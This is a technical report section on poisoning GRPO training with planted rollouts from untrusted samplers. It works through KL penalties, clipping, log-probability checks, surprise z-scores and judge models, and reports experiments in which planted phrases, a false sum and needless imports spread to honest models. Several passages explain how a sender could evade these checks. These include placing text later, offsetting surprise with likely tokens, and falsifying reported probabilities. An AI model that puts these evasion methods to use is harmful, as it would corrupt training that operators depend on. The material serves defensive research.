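The KL penalty matters more once the policy has learned the planted behavior, because the gradient from the advantage term then shrinks. Suppose a sender supplies 3 of the 12 answers in every group, all correct and all beginning with a planted word, while the policy's own 9 answers are all wrong. Let s be the share of the policy's own answers that begin with that word.

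The 3 planted answers push the word's logit up by 3 × 1.73 = 5.20. The policy's wrong answers that contain the word push it down by 9s × 0.58 = 5.20s. The net push is 5.20(1 − s). It falls to zero when every answer contains the word, because the word then no longer separates good answers from bad ones.

The penalty pulls the logit down by β(3 + 6s). (Answers with the word contribute (3 + 9s)(1 − s), and those without it contribute 9s².) The two forces balance at

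s = (5.20 − 3β) / (5.20 + 6β)

With β = 0.1, 84% of the policy's own answers would still begin with the planted word. With β = 0.001, 99.8% would. This fits Blagoev and colleagues' finding that β = 0.01 and 0.1 gave little protection. If the policy improves until 6 of its 9 answers are correct, the advantages shrink and the share at β = 0.1 settles at 61%.

If the sender leaves, the penalty can slowly remove the habit. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron et al., 2025) derives the average gradient of GRPO's penalty when the policy samples its own tokens. For a single logit, this gives an average pull of β(π − π_ref), which is close to β for a word that opens nearly every answer. The push during learning started at 5.20/12 = 0.43 per answer, so unlearning would begin at about a quarter of that strength with β = 0.1, and at less than a four-hundredth with β = 0.001.

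Data filtering can slow this further. When all the advantages in a group are zero, the policy-gradient term is also zero and cannot counteract the KL penalty, but INTELLECT-2 left these groups out of its batches.

### Restoring text that training had removed

The pull has no upper limit for a token that has become less likely than it was under the reference model. Suppose the reference model gives a token a probability of 0.01, and training has reduced the policy's probability for it to 0.00001. Then π_ref/π is 1,000, and the penalty pushes the token's probability up with a strength of 999β.

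An honest sampler will rarely submit such a token because the policy almost never writes it, but a person can type it into any answer, including a wrong one. With β = 0.001, the penalty pushes the token's probability up with a weight of 0.999, while an advantage of −0.58 pushes it down, so the token becomes more likely even though the answer failed. A sender who knows the reference model could restore a behavior that training had removed this way, without earning any reward.

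*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the technical report on a large open-weight model, reports that the same weakness can destabilize ordinary training. Tokens much less likely under the current policy than under the reference get disproportionately large weights, and the resulting noisy updates gradually degrade the model's answers.

### Bias, and DeepSeek's correction

The divergence KL(π ‖ π_ref) is an average over tokens drawn from the policy π. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) shows that the per-token estimate k averages to exactly this divergence if the tokens come from π. For tokens that π did not generate, the average is usually different.

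In the earlier two-token example, the policy gives X a probability of 0.9 and Y 0.1. If the reference gives them 0.95 and 0.05, k is 0.0015 for X and 0.193 for Y, and the average under π is 0.0207, which is the true divergence. If a sampler instead draws each token half the time, the average is 0.097, nearly five times the true value. The estimate can also be too low when a batch is full of text to which both models assign about the same low probability, because k is close to zero for such text.

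The remedy is to multiply each token's k by π/q, which is 1.8 for X and 0.2 for Y in this example and brings the average back to 0.0207. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning*, pointed out that GRPO leaves this weight out. DeepSeek's V3.2 model used a penalty that includes it:

β (π/π_old) × k

The extra factor also changes the gradient, because it depends on π. Writing ρ for π/π_old, the product rule gives ρk + ρ(1 − π_ref/π), and most of the terms cancel. The pull becomes

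βρ log(π/π_ref)

With ρ = 1, this pull keeps growing as a token becomes more likely, and it is much weaker for tokens that have become rare. In the example of the removed habit, the upward push shrinks from 999β to 6.9β, which the wrong answer's advantage would easily outweigh at β = 0.001.

The next table shows "Penguins" as its probability rises from a reference value of 0.000002, with an advantage of 1.73, β = 0.1 and ρ = 1.

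| Current probability | Pull, original GRPO | Net push | Pull, reweighted | Net push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000002 | 0 | 1.73 | 0 | 1.73 |
| 0.000004 | 0.05 | 1.68 | 0.07 | 1.66 |
| 0.00002 | 0.09 | 1.64 | 0.23 | 1.50 |
| 0.002 | 0.10 | 1.63 | 0.69 | 1.04 |
| 0.5 | 0.10 | 1.63 | 1.24 | 0.49 |

*Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes the original pull, 1 − π_ref/π, as a first-order approximation of the reweighted one, log(π/π_ref). The two agree while the policies are close, but the original levels off as a token's probability grows. The reweighted penalty would need a β of about 0.14 to stop "Penguins" near a probability of 0.5, whereas the original would need more than 1.73. Even the reweighted penalty would need a β of 0.75 to stop it after a tenfold rise, and neither penalty resists at first exposure.

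As with the clipped ratio, how well the reweighting removes the bias depends on how π_old is obtained. The V3.2 report says, in describing a separate masking rule, that π_old is the probability returned by the generation software. If a trainer recomputes π_old instead, ρ starts at 1 for every foreign token. The penalty's pull still has its logarithmic form, but the estimate remains biased toward whatever the sender submitted. If π_old is a reported probability, a false report changes ρ. For a token that the loss doesn't clip, ρ multiplies both the advantage and the penalty, so the sender can scale the whole update this way without changing the balance between the two.

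### Putting the penalty in the reward

PPO for language models usually subtracts β log(π/π_ref), summed over the answer's tokens, from the reward. If training had raised each of the five tokens in the planted penguin sentence to a probability of 0.5, their log-ratios would add up to 30.9. With β = 0.1, a correct answer containing the sentence would lose 3.1 points of reward and rank below a wrong answer without it. With β = 0.001, it would lose only 0.03.

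Shah and colleagues compared the placements on mathematics, using a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Subtracting the log-ratio from the reward gave the best results. Compared with GRPO's penalty, it improved the Qwen model's performance at β = 0.05 by a relative 6% on mathematics and 19% on science questions outside its training domain. GRPO's penalty was stable but gave weaker results. Subtracting k from the reward made training collapse partly or completely at every β they tried. Using the plain log-ratio as a loss term was also unreliable, which makes sense because its gradient is the same for every token and doesn't depend on the reference.

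In verl, setting `algorithm.use_kl_in_reward=True` and `algorithm.kl_penalty="kl"` selects the version that did best. Shah and colleagues note that all four configurations, including this one, are biased when another policy generated the answers, and that exact importance weights for whole answers would vary too much to be practical.

### Coefficients in use

INTELLECT-2 used β = 0.001. With rewards of 0 and 1, the smallest positive advantage in its groups of 16 would be 0.26, more than 250 times the penalty's largest pull on a rising token. Jaghouar and colleagues tried larger values because their models tended to collapse after a period of increasingly random answers. A larger coefficient delayed the collapse but also slowed learning, so they decided against it as a remedy. According to Shah and colleagues, Prime-RL, the training library built for the run, has apparently since dropped the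 penalty from its loss.

Recipes from 2026 differ on whether to include the penalty. *Trajectory-Refined Distillation* (2026) trains its GRPO baseline in verl with a penalty toward the initial model, using the same coefficient of 0.001. *Aryabhata 2* (2026), a model for science and mathematics problems, omits the penalty because a second model would not fit in the memory of its two H100 chips. *DAPO* and SAPO had already dropped it in 2025. The penalty is still standard in training on human preferences, where a learned model gives the rewards. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* calls it the most popular form of regularization as of 2026.

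The trend in mathematics has a sound basis. DeepSeek found that a weak penalty, or none, can work better there, and in experiments by Shah and colleagues, scores fell as β rose. However, when they trained a 4-billion-parameter model on answers from weights 5, 10 or 20 versions old, a coefficient of 0.005 stabilized otherwise unstable training. This is a good reason to include the term in an asynchronous run, but a coefficient that small would barely slow the learning of planted text.

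### A fixed reference or the latest policy

Some trainers penalize divergence from a recent policy instead of a fixed reference. The GRPO baseline in *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) uses the policy that generated the current batch, with β = 0.04. Without this penalty, training collapsed on tasks where the only reward comes at the end.

With π_old in place of π_ref, GRPO's pull is β(1 − 1/ρ), where ρ is the update ratio. The pull is zero at the first update on each batch, so it is always zero if each batch gets only one update. *A Unified Framework for Rethinking Policy Divergence Measures in GRPO* (2026) proves that a hard limit on k in this setting is equivalent to a lower and an upper limit on ρ. For example, k stays below 0.0157 when ρ is between about 0.84 and 1.2. Like clipping, such a limit can resist a sudden jump within a batch but not slow growth over many batches.

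A fixed reference stays at the policy's starting point, so the KL penalty can oppose slow changes that every batch-by-batch limit would allow. It also opposes slow, legitimate learning. As a compromise, many developers replace the reference from time to time, as Zhang, Liu and colleagues do, so that the policy can move further from its starting point.

Replacing the reference also makes it harder to detect any planted habit the policy has already learned, because the new reference has the same habit. Suppose "Penguins" has reached a probability of 0.5 when the trainer copies the policy into the reference. The penalty then stops pulling that probability down. If the operator later discovers the planted sentence and trains the model out of it, GRPO's penalty pushes the probability back toward 0.5, and this upward push reaches 9β when the probability has fallen to 0.05. An operator should check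 a new reference for planted text before adopting it, or keep the old one for comparison.

Two methods from 2026 tie the policy directly to the distribution that generated the rollouts. *Off-Policy Learning to Reason Works Because It Is More Pessimistic* (2026) discusses objectives that use the old policy's samples without importance weights and train the current policy toward a target log-ratio. Zhang (2026), in *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization*, derives the target in closed form:

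target probability ∝ q × exp(advantage/β)

If all tokens at a position are equally good, the target is q itself. Like the penalty of Bai and colleagues, this is suitable when the sampler is an outdated copy of the trainer, but it pulls the policy toward the sender's text when the sampler is untrusted.

Zhang assumes that the logged probabilities are the ones the sampler used and that nobody filters answers by their outcome. An untrusted sender can violate both assumptions.

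## Rejecting rollouts by recomputed log-probability

A sender can report a false probability for a token, but the trainer can compute the probability itself with its own weights. An operator can use these recomputed log-probabilities to reject implausible rollouts before the trainer learns from them. The check has four steps:

1. Fix the decoding settings and publish them to every sampler.
2. Run the submitted tokens through the trainer's model in one forward pass.
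3. Test single tokens, then the whole answer.
4. Drop the token, the rollout or the group.

### Settings and cost

A token that is ordinary under one set of sampling settings can be impossible under another, so the settings come first. Temperature divides the logits before the softmax, so values below 1 favor likely tokens. Top-k sampling allows only the k most likely tokens at each position, and Blagoev and colleagues used k = 50. In *Gumbel Substitution*, Fanucci and El Hassani (2026) set a temperature of 1 with no top-k or top-p limit for Reliquary, an open network that pays strangers for rollouts. Reliquary runs on subnet 81 of Bittensor, where Templar Research's grail-v0 ran earlier.

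Scoring finished text is faster than generating it because the model processes all the tokens in parallel. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter et al., 2025), a paper on verifying the output of AI providers, reports that scoring is often three to five times as fast as generation.

The check adds almost no computation if the trainer already recomputes π_old, as INTELLECT-2's did. Other trainers can run the tests during the training pass, after computing the probabilities but before computing gradients. Fanucci and El Hassani do this and remove failed rollouts from the loss immediately. Their tests on whole groups finish too late for that, so the trainer cancels a rejected group's contribution with a second pass that reverses the sign of every advantage.

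In grail-v0, validators checked a sample of the rollouts while the trainer was already using them. A cheater could therefore influence one six-minute window of training before being banned. The ban may deter people who cheat for money, but someone who only wants to plant a sentence might accept it.

### Tests on single tokens

If samplers may use only the 50 most likely tokens, a token ranked 51st or lower should not appear in a completion. Blagoev and colleagues check every token of a completion this way. Rounding can swap the ranks of two tokens near the cutoff, so a strict rule will sometimes reject text that was sampled correctly. Karvonen and colleagues give an excluded token an infinite score, then cap that score and average it with the others so that one such token can't determine the result by itself.

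When the model is confident, a token can rank in the top 50 and still be very improbable. If the model's first choice has a probability of 0.9999, the next 49 tokens share at most 0.0001, yet they all pass a top-50 check. This check stopped the phrase that Blagoev and colleagues planted but not the equation 2 + 2 = 5, and they suspect that is because the digit 5 was within the top 50.

A probability floor rejects any token below a set probability, whatever its rank. Radvand, Duenyas and Tewari (2025), in *A Training-free Method for LLM Text Attribution*, point out that a model cannot have generated text containing a token to which it assigns zero probability. But softmax gives every token some probability, so without top-k or top-p sampling, no single token can prove that the model didn't generate the text.

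Longer answers take more compute to generate, so whoever runs the sampler has a reason to stop early. To guard against this, Jaghouar and colleagues accepted an answer in INTELLECT-2 only if it reached the maximum length or ended with an end-of-sequence token to which the model gave a probability above 0.1.

This rule also rejects some honest answers. Suppose the model gives the end-of-sequence token a probability of 0.00001 at each of 4,000 positions. About 4% of honest answers would stop at one of those positions, and the rule would reject all of those answers. On instruction-following tasks, Fanucci and El Hassani saw honest answers end on a token with a probability as low as 0.00000066. They test the random draw instead.

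### Two humps and the 10th percentile

INTELLECT-2 also examined the distribution of token probabilities in each answer. A sampler can save money by generating text with a small model and then running it once through the correct model. This is enough to pass TOPLOC, which checks the model's activations but not the sampled tokens. When a model samples its own text, most tokens have probabilities near 1, and lower probabilities are progressively rarer. A smaller model sometimes picks tokens that the larger one would almost never pick, which adds a second peak near 0.

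Jaghouar and colleagues describe looking for this shape but give no numerical rule. Templar Research tried several statistics for grail-v0, including the bimodality coefficient, and found most of them too noisy. The most reliable was the 10th percentile of the token probabilities, with the median as a second measure for harder cases.

Validators recomputed log-probabilities over the whole answer to catch a substituted model. They also computed them over the opening alone, because some participants had been changing the first few tokens to leak the solution. The leak made answers much shorter, since the model no longer had to reason its way to the result.

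Testing the opening separately helps detect short insertions. Five improbable tokens make up 2.5% of a 200-token answer, too few to move the 10th percentile much. In a 32-token opening they make up 16%, so the 10th percentile drops to the level of the inserted tokens. A sender who knows this can avoid this test by inserting the text later in the answer.

### Surprise over a whole answer

A token's surprise is its negative log-probability, −log p. If the model samples the token itself, the expected surprise is the sum of p × (−log p) over the vocabulary, which is the entropy of the distribution. The difference between surprise and entropy therefore averages zero at every position, whatever text came before. An operator can add up these differences and divide by their expected spread:

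z = Σ(surprise − entropy) / √Σ(variance)

The variance at a position is the sum of p × (log p)² over the vocabulary minus the square of the entropy, and the forward pass gives the probabilities needed to compute both. The variances add across positions, even though each token depends on earlier ones, because the difference between a token's log-probability and its expected value averages zero given the preceding text. For long answers that the policy generated, z is roughly normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so it exceeds 3 about once in 740 answers.

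Mudireddy, Bell and Mudumbai (2024) proved in *Slaves to the Law of Large Numbers* that the average surprise of a text the model wrote converges to the average entropy as the text gets longer. Radvand and colleagues proved that the error rate of a test based on this fact falls exponentially with length, provided the other source differs from the model by some minimum amount. If the model wrote all but five tokens of a long answer, the answer hardly differs on average, so extra length doesn't help.

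Suppose that entropy is 0.5 nats (the unit of natural logarithms) and variance is 1 at every position. A token with a probability of 0.0001 has a surprise of 9.21, which is 8.71 above the entropy, so five of them add 43.6. If the other tokens match the entropy on average, then in a 200-token answer

z = 43.6 / √200 = 3.1

which would make most operators suspicious. In a 4,000-token answer, z is 43.6/√4000 = 0.7, and about a quarter of honest answers score higher than that. It would take 22 such tokens to bring z above 3.

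A probability floor of 0.0001 catches the five tokens in an answer of any length, but it can also reject answers the policy did generate. If tokens at or below the floor hold 0.1% of the probability mass at each step, a 4,000-token answer sampled from the policy contains about four of them on average.

| Answer length | z with five planted tokens | Tokens at or below 0.0001 in an honest answer | Honest answers rejected by the floor |
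|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 3.1 | 0.2 | 18% |
| 1,000 | 1.4 | 1 | 63% |
| 4,000 | 0.7 | 4 | 98% |

A useful floor has to be based on measurements of honest rollouts, because a floor low enough to be safe without them is too low to be useful. Qwen3 has a vocabulary of 152,000 tokens, so at each position the tokens with probabilities below a floor f have a combined probability of at most 152,000 × f. To guarantee from this bound alone that no more than 1% of honest 4,000-token answers fail, f would have to be about 0.000000000016. "Penguins", with a probability of 0.000002, would pass.

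Testing short windows of text works better because planted words usually occur together. In a 20-token window, the same five tokens give a z of 9.7, while a single honest token of the same probability adds only 1.9. *An Information-Theoretic Approach for Detecting Edits in AI-Generated Text* (2023) similarly tests individual sentences for edits. A 4,000-token answer contains many windows, so the threshold must be higher than for a single test. The normal approximation is also poor for so few tokens, another reason to set the threshold from honest data.

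In the earlier penguin sentence, only "Penguins" and "accountants" fall below the 0.0001 floor, because "make" and "excellent" aren't especially unlikely once the sentence has begun. A short window makes the sentence much easier to detect. Its z is 2.3 when computed over 200 tokens, which is below a limit of 3, but 7.1 when computed over 20.

### Answers that are too probable

A very negative z is suspicious too. A sampler that always takes the most likely token passes every top-k test and nearly every floor, but its surprise is too low. If it averages 0.2 nats where the entropy is 0.5, z is −4.2 after 200 tokens. Such a sampler is not using the published settings, and its answers lack the variety GRPO needs to compare good attempts with bad ones.

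Likely tokens can also offset unlikely ones. If each likely token's negative log-probability is 0.3 nats below the entropy, about 145 of them would cancel the five planted tokens and bring z back to 0. An operator can reduce this problem by testing windows of tokens and checking for both high and low values.

Karvonen and colleagues used a similar trick on a model with weights reduced to 4 bits. They adjusted its temperature until its average surprise matched that of the correct model, and detectors based on average surprise then did little better than chance. Subtracting the entropy changes what a cheat has to match, but anyone with the weights can compute z and tune an answer to it.

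### Setting the thresholds

The trainer has to calculate surprise and entropy from the distribution that an honest sampler would use. In the earlier two-token example, a temperature of 0.5 changes the probabilities from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.988 and 0.012. If the trainer scores samples drawn at that temperature using a temperature of 1, the predicted average surprise is 0.325 nats but the actual average is 0.132, so 200 tokens from an honest sampler give a z of −4.1. Similarly, with top-k or top-p sampling, the trainer has to remove the excluded tokens and rescale the remaining probabilities.

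The same sensitivity makes average surprise good at detecting a wrong temperature. In tests of one model on several kinds of hardware, it detected a rise from 1.0 to 1.1. Karvonen and colleagues' main method, which uses a shared random seed, missed that change. But average surprise needed about 5 to 10 times as many samples as their method to detect some other faults, including reduced precision.

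Numerical mismatch and outdated weights can slightly raise the surprisal that the trainer computes for an honest sampler's tokens. If the average excess is d nats per token and the per-token variance is 1, z shifts by d√T in an answer of T tokens. An excess of 0.02 shifts it by 0.3 in 200 tokens and by 1.3 in 4,000. A single threshold for all lengths will therefore reject a larger share of long answers than of short ones, unless the test subtracts the excess that is normal for honest samplers.

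Scoring each rollout with the weights that generated it would avoid the effect of staleness, but the operator would have to keep old versions of the model, and the check could no longer reuse the trainer's recomputation. Fanucci and El Hassani use only the latest weights. Their main test also uses the random draw, but its results show how easily a threshold can become wrong. In simulations with honest samplers four steps behind, the test rejected no rollouts at a learning rate of 0.000002, but 4 of 384 coding rollouts at 0.000005. In another trial, 48 of 150 audits failed, all because a queue had delayed them until the weights were at least nine versions apart.

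Karvonen and colleagues recommend generating text on trusted machines, scoring it the same way as submissions, and using those scores to choose the threshold. They evaluated their detectors at a false-positive rate of 1%. The trusted sample can include every type of hardware the operator accepts, but a more varied sample makes small faults harder to detect. For one model, they left out Hugging Face's generation software because its normal differences were as large as those caused by storing intermediate results in 8 bits.

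They also cap extreme scores so that a few outliers don't dominate the average. A cap at the 99.9th percentile of honest scores worked well for finding reduced precision, while the 99.999th was better for rare bugs. The higher cap is also better for finding planted text, since the outliers may be the planted words.

At a false-positive rate of 1%, a batch of 4,096 honest rollouts loses about 41. These contain more unlikely tokens than usual, and some may be the first examples of a better method. Fanucci and El Hassani show that the drift caused by such filtering is at most the share of rollouts excluded times the average gradient size of the excluded rollouts. In their production run, the tests excluded 1.46% of rollouts, and rejecting whole groups removed at most another 1.0%.

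### What to drop

Masking single tokens leaves the predictable parts of a planted sentence in the loss, and dropping the whole rollout avoids this. The trainer should drop the rollout before computing advantages. Suppose 3 of 12 answers are correct and the operator rejects one of the three. With the old advantages, the two remaining correct answers have 1.73 each and the nine wrong answers have −0.58 each. These total −1.73, so the group pushes the model away from its answers on average. Recomputing the advantages for the 11 remaining answers gives 2.12 for each correct answer and −0.47 for each wrong one, and these sum to zero across the group.

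Dropping the whole group when one rollout fails discards a lot of honest data if false rejections are common. If 1% of honest rollouts are falsely rejected, 15% of honest groups of 16 contain at least one false rejection. Dropping the group makes more sense when one sender supplied every answer in it. Blagoev and colleagues suggest an attack in which such a sender fills half the group with gibberish, which earns no reward and so raises the advantage of the poisoned half. Reliquary rejects a group if its rollouts fail on average or if any one of them fails badly.

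The operator can also judge a sampler on many answers together. Templar Research treated a low 10th percentile as a soft warning, because honest answers sometimes had one, and banned a participant only when a significant fraction of their sampled rollouts failed. Combining answers also makes the surprise test stronger. If a sampler plants five tokens in each of 100 answers of 4,000 tokens, the combined z is 6.9 instead of 0.7. But an honest excess of 0.02 nats per token over the same number of answers gives a z of 12.6, so the operator has to compare the sampler with honest samplers on similar hardware.

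Existing rejection options in training libraries may not catch rollouts the policy did not generate. Swift's *Training-Inference-Mismatch* documents a mask that drops tokens or sequences with a sampler ratio above a threshold, 2 by default. Planted tokens have low ratios, so the mask keeps them. Swift also offers DeepSeek-V3.2's sequence mask, which drops an answer only if its advantage is negative, so a poisoned completion with a positive advantage always passes. However, Swift can log `training_log_ppl`, the average surprise under the trainer's model.

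### Samplers with different models

All these tests require the sampler and trainer to hold the same model, apart from small differences in the age of the weights and in numerical precision. In a swarm like SAPO, where participants train different models, an answer honestly generated by one model can have very low probability under another. Blagoev and colleagues note that checking it properly would require a copy of every participant's model, which isn't practical. Even a loose probability threshold would tend to reject the unlikely answers that make sharing worthwhile.

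### Comparing reported and recomputed values

If samplers report log-probabilities, the trainer can compare them with its own. The two should match closely when both sides use the same model. *LEGO-RL* (2026), which describes a training system for coding agents, found that a rollout's average log-probability differed between sampler and trainer by less than 0.003 in 99% of cases. *MOLT* (2026) reports gaps between 0.0003 and 0.0012 while training a 753-billion-parameter model, and its consistency check removed no rollouts. Both sets of results come at least partly from mixture-of-experts models, and both systems replayed the sampler's choice of subnetworks in the trainer. An untrusted sampler could falsify those choices too.

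*LOGIC* (Singh, 2025) describes a check for Inference.net, a network with up to 10,000 GPUs belonging to independent operators. Each operator returns the most likely tokens at every position with their log-probabilities. By default, the verifier recomputes the log-probabilities at 10 randomly chosen positions and compares the two sets with a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions.

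The test accepts an operator if its p-value is at least 0.95. This threshold is unusually high because an honest operator's values should be almost identical to the verifier's. In trials with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, honest operators had p-values above 0.999, compared with about 0.15 for an 8-bit version and about 0.006 for a 1-billion-parameter model.

Singh argues that this catches operators who generate text with a cheaper model. It does if they report that model's log-probabilities, but they could instead run the finished text through the correct model and report its values, as participants in grail-v0 did to pass its proofs. Karvonen and colleagues place LOGIC among the methods that show only that the correct model can reproduce the reported values, not that it generated the tokens.

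Comparing reported with recomputed log-probabilities still helps find faulty software, wrong weights and careless cheating. It also detects a person who types a sentence and truthfully reports a probability of 1 for each word. But a false report that passes the comparison also defeats corrections based on the sampler ratio, so the operator still has to test how surprising the tokens are under the policy.

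## Testing with planted rollouts, and what gets through

Likelihood tests can catch planted text only if the policy would rarely have written it, which depends on what the sender wants the model to learn. Blagoev and colleagues ran the main experiment on this question. They planted four kinds of content in GRPO training, measured how much honest models picked up, and then tried a KL penalty, a top-50 check and a judge model as defenses.

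### Four nodes, one of them malicious

Each of the four nodes trained its own copy of a Qwen2.5 model, with no central trainer. The nodes exchanged answers as text and each computed its own update from the full set, so every honest node trained partly on answers from machines it did not control. The main experiments used models with 1.5 billion parameters, and a follow-up used 3 billion. Each batch had 384 answers, 12 for each of 32 prompts. The nodes made one update per batch at a learning rate of 0.00002. Blagoev and colleagues repeated the experiments with five random seeds.

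The malicious node supplied a quarter of the answers. In some experiments all nodes answered the same prompts, so 3 of the 12 answers in every group came from the malicious node. In others, each node chose 8 prompts of its own and wrote all 12 answers to each. The malicious node had the correct solutions, which is realistic when the problems come from public datasets. The checker tested only the final answer.

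To measure uptake, Blagoev and colleagues had the honest models answer validation problems and counted the answers that contained the planted content.

### What the honest models learned

| Planted content | Effect on the honest 1.5-billion-parameter models |
|---|---|
| An irrelevant phrase, "All hail to the thief" | In nearly 100% of answers within about 40 iterations |
| A false sum, 2 + 2 = 5 | In about 90% of the answers that add or multiply 2 and 2 |
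| An import of an unneeded code library | In over 50% of programs |
| Needless length | Answers more than doubled in length |

An iteration here is one batch and one update. At 96 malicious answers per batch, the phrase needed at most 3,840 planted answers to take over, which is fewer answers than INTELLECT-2 used in a single round. In the first 15 iterations, the honest models often wrote something a word or two away from the phrase, so a search for only the exact text would miss this early stage.

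For the false sum, the attacker picked problems whose solutions add or multiply 2 and 2. Uptake passed 50% within 20 iterations. The honest models got worse at problems that need this calculation, but their performance on other problems hardly changed, so an average test score would probably not reveal the damage.

The figure for the import understates what the models learned. Blagoev and colleagues counted a success only if a program ran the planted code. Many programs needed none of the library's four operations, and some called a function the library did not have. The honest models' rewards dropped noticeably in the import experiment but only slightly in the phrase experiment, so an operator watching the reward curve might have noticed the import but not the phrase.

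With the 3-billion-parameter models, uptake still exceeded 50% after 20 iterations, although most attacks took longer to succeed. The import attack did surprisingly badly, and Blagoev and colleagues suggest that larger models may correct such behavior quickly. The length attack worked much better than on the small models, perhaps because larger models are better at long reasoning.

These speeds will not carry over directly to a large run, because the learning rate was about 67 times INTELLECT-2's. If the speed of uptake were proportional to the learning rate, 40 updates would become about 2,700, or roughly 335 of INTELLECT-2's eight-update rounds. This crude estimate suggests that a run of ordinary length at a low learning rate could end before such a phrase had spread completely.

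### How many planted answers it takes

Blagoev and colleagues also studied how the effect depends on the share of planted answers, using the advantage formula instead of further training runs. Suppose that a share p of a group's answers is planted and correct, and all the others are wrong. Each planted answer has an advantage of √((1 − p)/p). Multiplying by p gives their combined push:

√(p(1 − p))

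The push is largest, at 0.5, when half the answers are planted. It falls slowly, to 0.43 at a quarter and 0.40 at a fifth, because correct answers have a higher advantage when they are rarer, which partly makes up for their smaller number.

By the same formula, an imperfect filter reduces the push by less than its catch rate suggests. If a filter removes two of the three planted answers (67%) from a group of 12, one of the remaining 10 is still planted, and the push falls only from 0.43 to 0.30.

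Correct answers from honest nodes weaken the attack more reliably. With three planted answers in a group of 12, each has these advantages:

| Correct answers among the 9 honest ones | Advantage of each planted answer |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.73 |
| 3 | 1.00 |
| 6 | 0.58 |
| 8 | 0.30 |

If all nine honest answers are correct, the advantage is zero. Planted content therefore spreads fastest early in training and on problems the model cannot yet solve. The experiments favored the attacker because they began with a small base model that at first wrote mostly gibberish, but Blagoev and colleagues calculate that the effect remains strong when honest answers earn an average reward of 0.4.

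### The KL penalty and the top-50 check

Blagoev and colleagues repeated the phrase experiment with a KL penalty at β = 0.01 and β = 0.1. Neither value gave much protection, and the penalty slowed learning in runs without an attacker. The earlier calculation of the balance between the penalty and the advantage explains why.

The top-50 check rejects any answer containing a token outside the model's 50 most likely choices. Averaged over 20 iterations, it caught 100% of the answers with the planted phrase but only 21.5% of those with the false sum. It also stopped the import but not the length attack.

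The policy's probabilities explain these differences. A model starting a solution about the price of laptops is unlikely to write "All hail to the thief", so at least one of those tokens ranks below 50th. An unfamiliar library's name is similarly improbable at the top of a program. In the false sum, every token is ordinary except the final digit, and Blagoev and colleagues explain in a summary of the study that most models could plausibly write 5 after "2 + 2 =".

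Measuring surprise over the whole answer wouldn't help much either. Even if the policy gave the 5 a probability of 0.0001, the digit would add only 9.2/√200 = 0.65 to the z-score of a 200-token answer with a variance of 1 per token. A probability floor high enough to catch it would also reject many answers that the policy did generate.

In the length attack there was nothing for the check to find. A long, correct solution can consist entirely of likely tokens.

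A likelihood test can also weaken during a run. If some false sums get through and the policy's probability of writing 5 rises to 0.3, later copies look like ordinary samples. Scoring answers with a frozen earlier model as well would keep the standard fixed, but as training went on, legitimately learned methods would also become less likely under that model.

### The judge model

The other defense used a separate model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, as a judge. It wrote a short criticism of each incoming answer, then accepted or rejected the answer. Rejected answers had their reward set to 0. The judge needs no token probabilities, so it also works when the nodes train different models.

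The judge caught 91.7% of the answers with the phrase and 95.2% of those with the false sum. It did far better than the top-50 check on the false sum because it assesses whether a statement is true and relevant, and 2 + 2 = 5 is false however plausible the digit is. Long answers are harder to fault when every step is correct. Blagoev and colleagues report in the conference version, published in July 2026, that the defenses stopped every attack except the length attack.

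| Planted content | Top-50 check | Judge model |
|---|---|---|
| Phrase | Caught 100% | Caught 91.7% |
| False sum | Caught 21.5% | Caught 95.2% |
| Import | Stopped it | Did not work on code |
| Length | Failed | Failed |

The judge missed 8.3% of the phrase answers, and a missed answer can have more influence when the judge catches others in its group. If a group's only correct answers are three planted ones and the judge catches two, the third's advantage rises from 1.73 to 3.32. If the judge's errors were independent, at least one planted answer would get through in 23% of groups with three planted answers. The judge also made honest learning less efficient.

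The judge's performance depended on how Blagoev and colleagues ran it. It did poorly when it always chose its most likely next token, and on some tasks when it gave a verdict without writing out its reasoning. Allowing it a wider choice of tokens let too many attacks through by chance. They also note that an attacker could try to write text that manipulates the judge, but they did not test this.

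The model being trained failed completely as its own judge. Early on, it rarely gave a readable verdict. Later it accepted everything, because training rewarded it for high-scoring answers and never for correctly rejecting an answer. When asked to rewrite incoming answers, the model sometimes removed the planted text and sometimes repeated it.

### Would clipping over several updates have helped?

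Blagoev and colleagues left clipping out of their loss because it does nothing when each batch gets only one update, so their results are evidence about GRPO without effective clipping. Some trainers in real use also lack effective clipping. Fanucci and El Hassani trained a 9-billion-parameter model on the open network Reliquary for 158 optimizer steps, with one step per batch and no KL penalty, so neither clipping nor a KL penalty could act on outside rollouts.

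With several updates per batch, clipping should at least slow the spread of rare tokens. Even if it limited every token's probability to a 1.2-fold increase per batch, a probability could grow 1,470-fold in 40 batches, enough to go from 0.00034 to 0.5. Content whose tokens all start with probabilities above about 1 in 3,000 could then spread as fast as the phrase did in the experiment. Rarer tokens would take longer, though probably not as much longer as this calculation suggests, because in practice probabilities can grow by more than the limit.

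No published experiment appears to have tested clipping against planted rollouts. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (Sanderson, Wang and colleagues, 2026) discusses the GRPO attack but leaves it out of its experiments, which assume that a trusted party generates all the rollouts. The remaining evidence comes from runs in which nobody tried to plant rollouts.

One such result suggests that clipping changes how quickly a policy moves but not where it ends up. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (Gao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) studies the fixed points of training, where the average update is zero. The policy no longer changes there, so its update ratios stay at 1 and clipping has nothing to remove. In simulations with clipping and up to eight passes over each batch, the policies stayed within 0.074 of the predicted fixed points, measured as the sum of absolute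 differences in probability. By the same measure, the fixed points of GRPO and the paper's proposed method were 0.50 to 1.10 apart.

*Rate or Fate?* (2026), an analysis of training with unreliable reward checkers, similarly finds that when each step is much smaller than the clip range, neither clipping nor importance weighting changes the leading term of the average update. Both results assume rollouts from the policy itself. If they also hold for planted text, and a sender keeps submitting the same phrase, the policy would eventually adopt it about as much with clipping as without.

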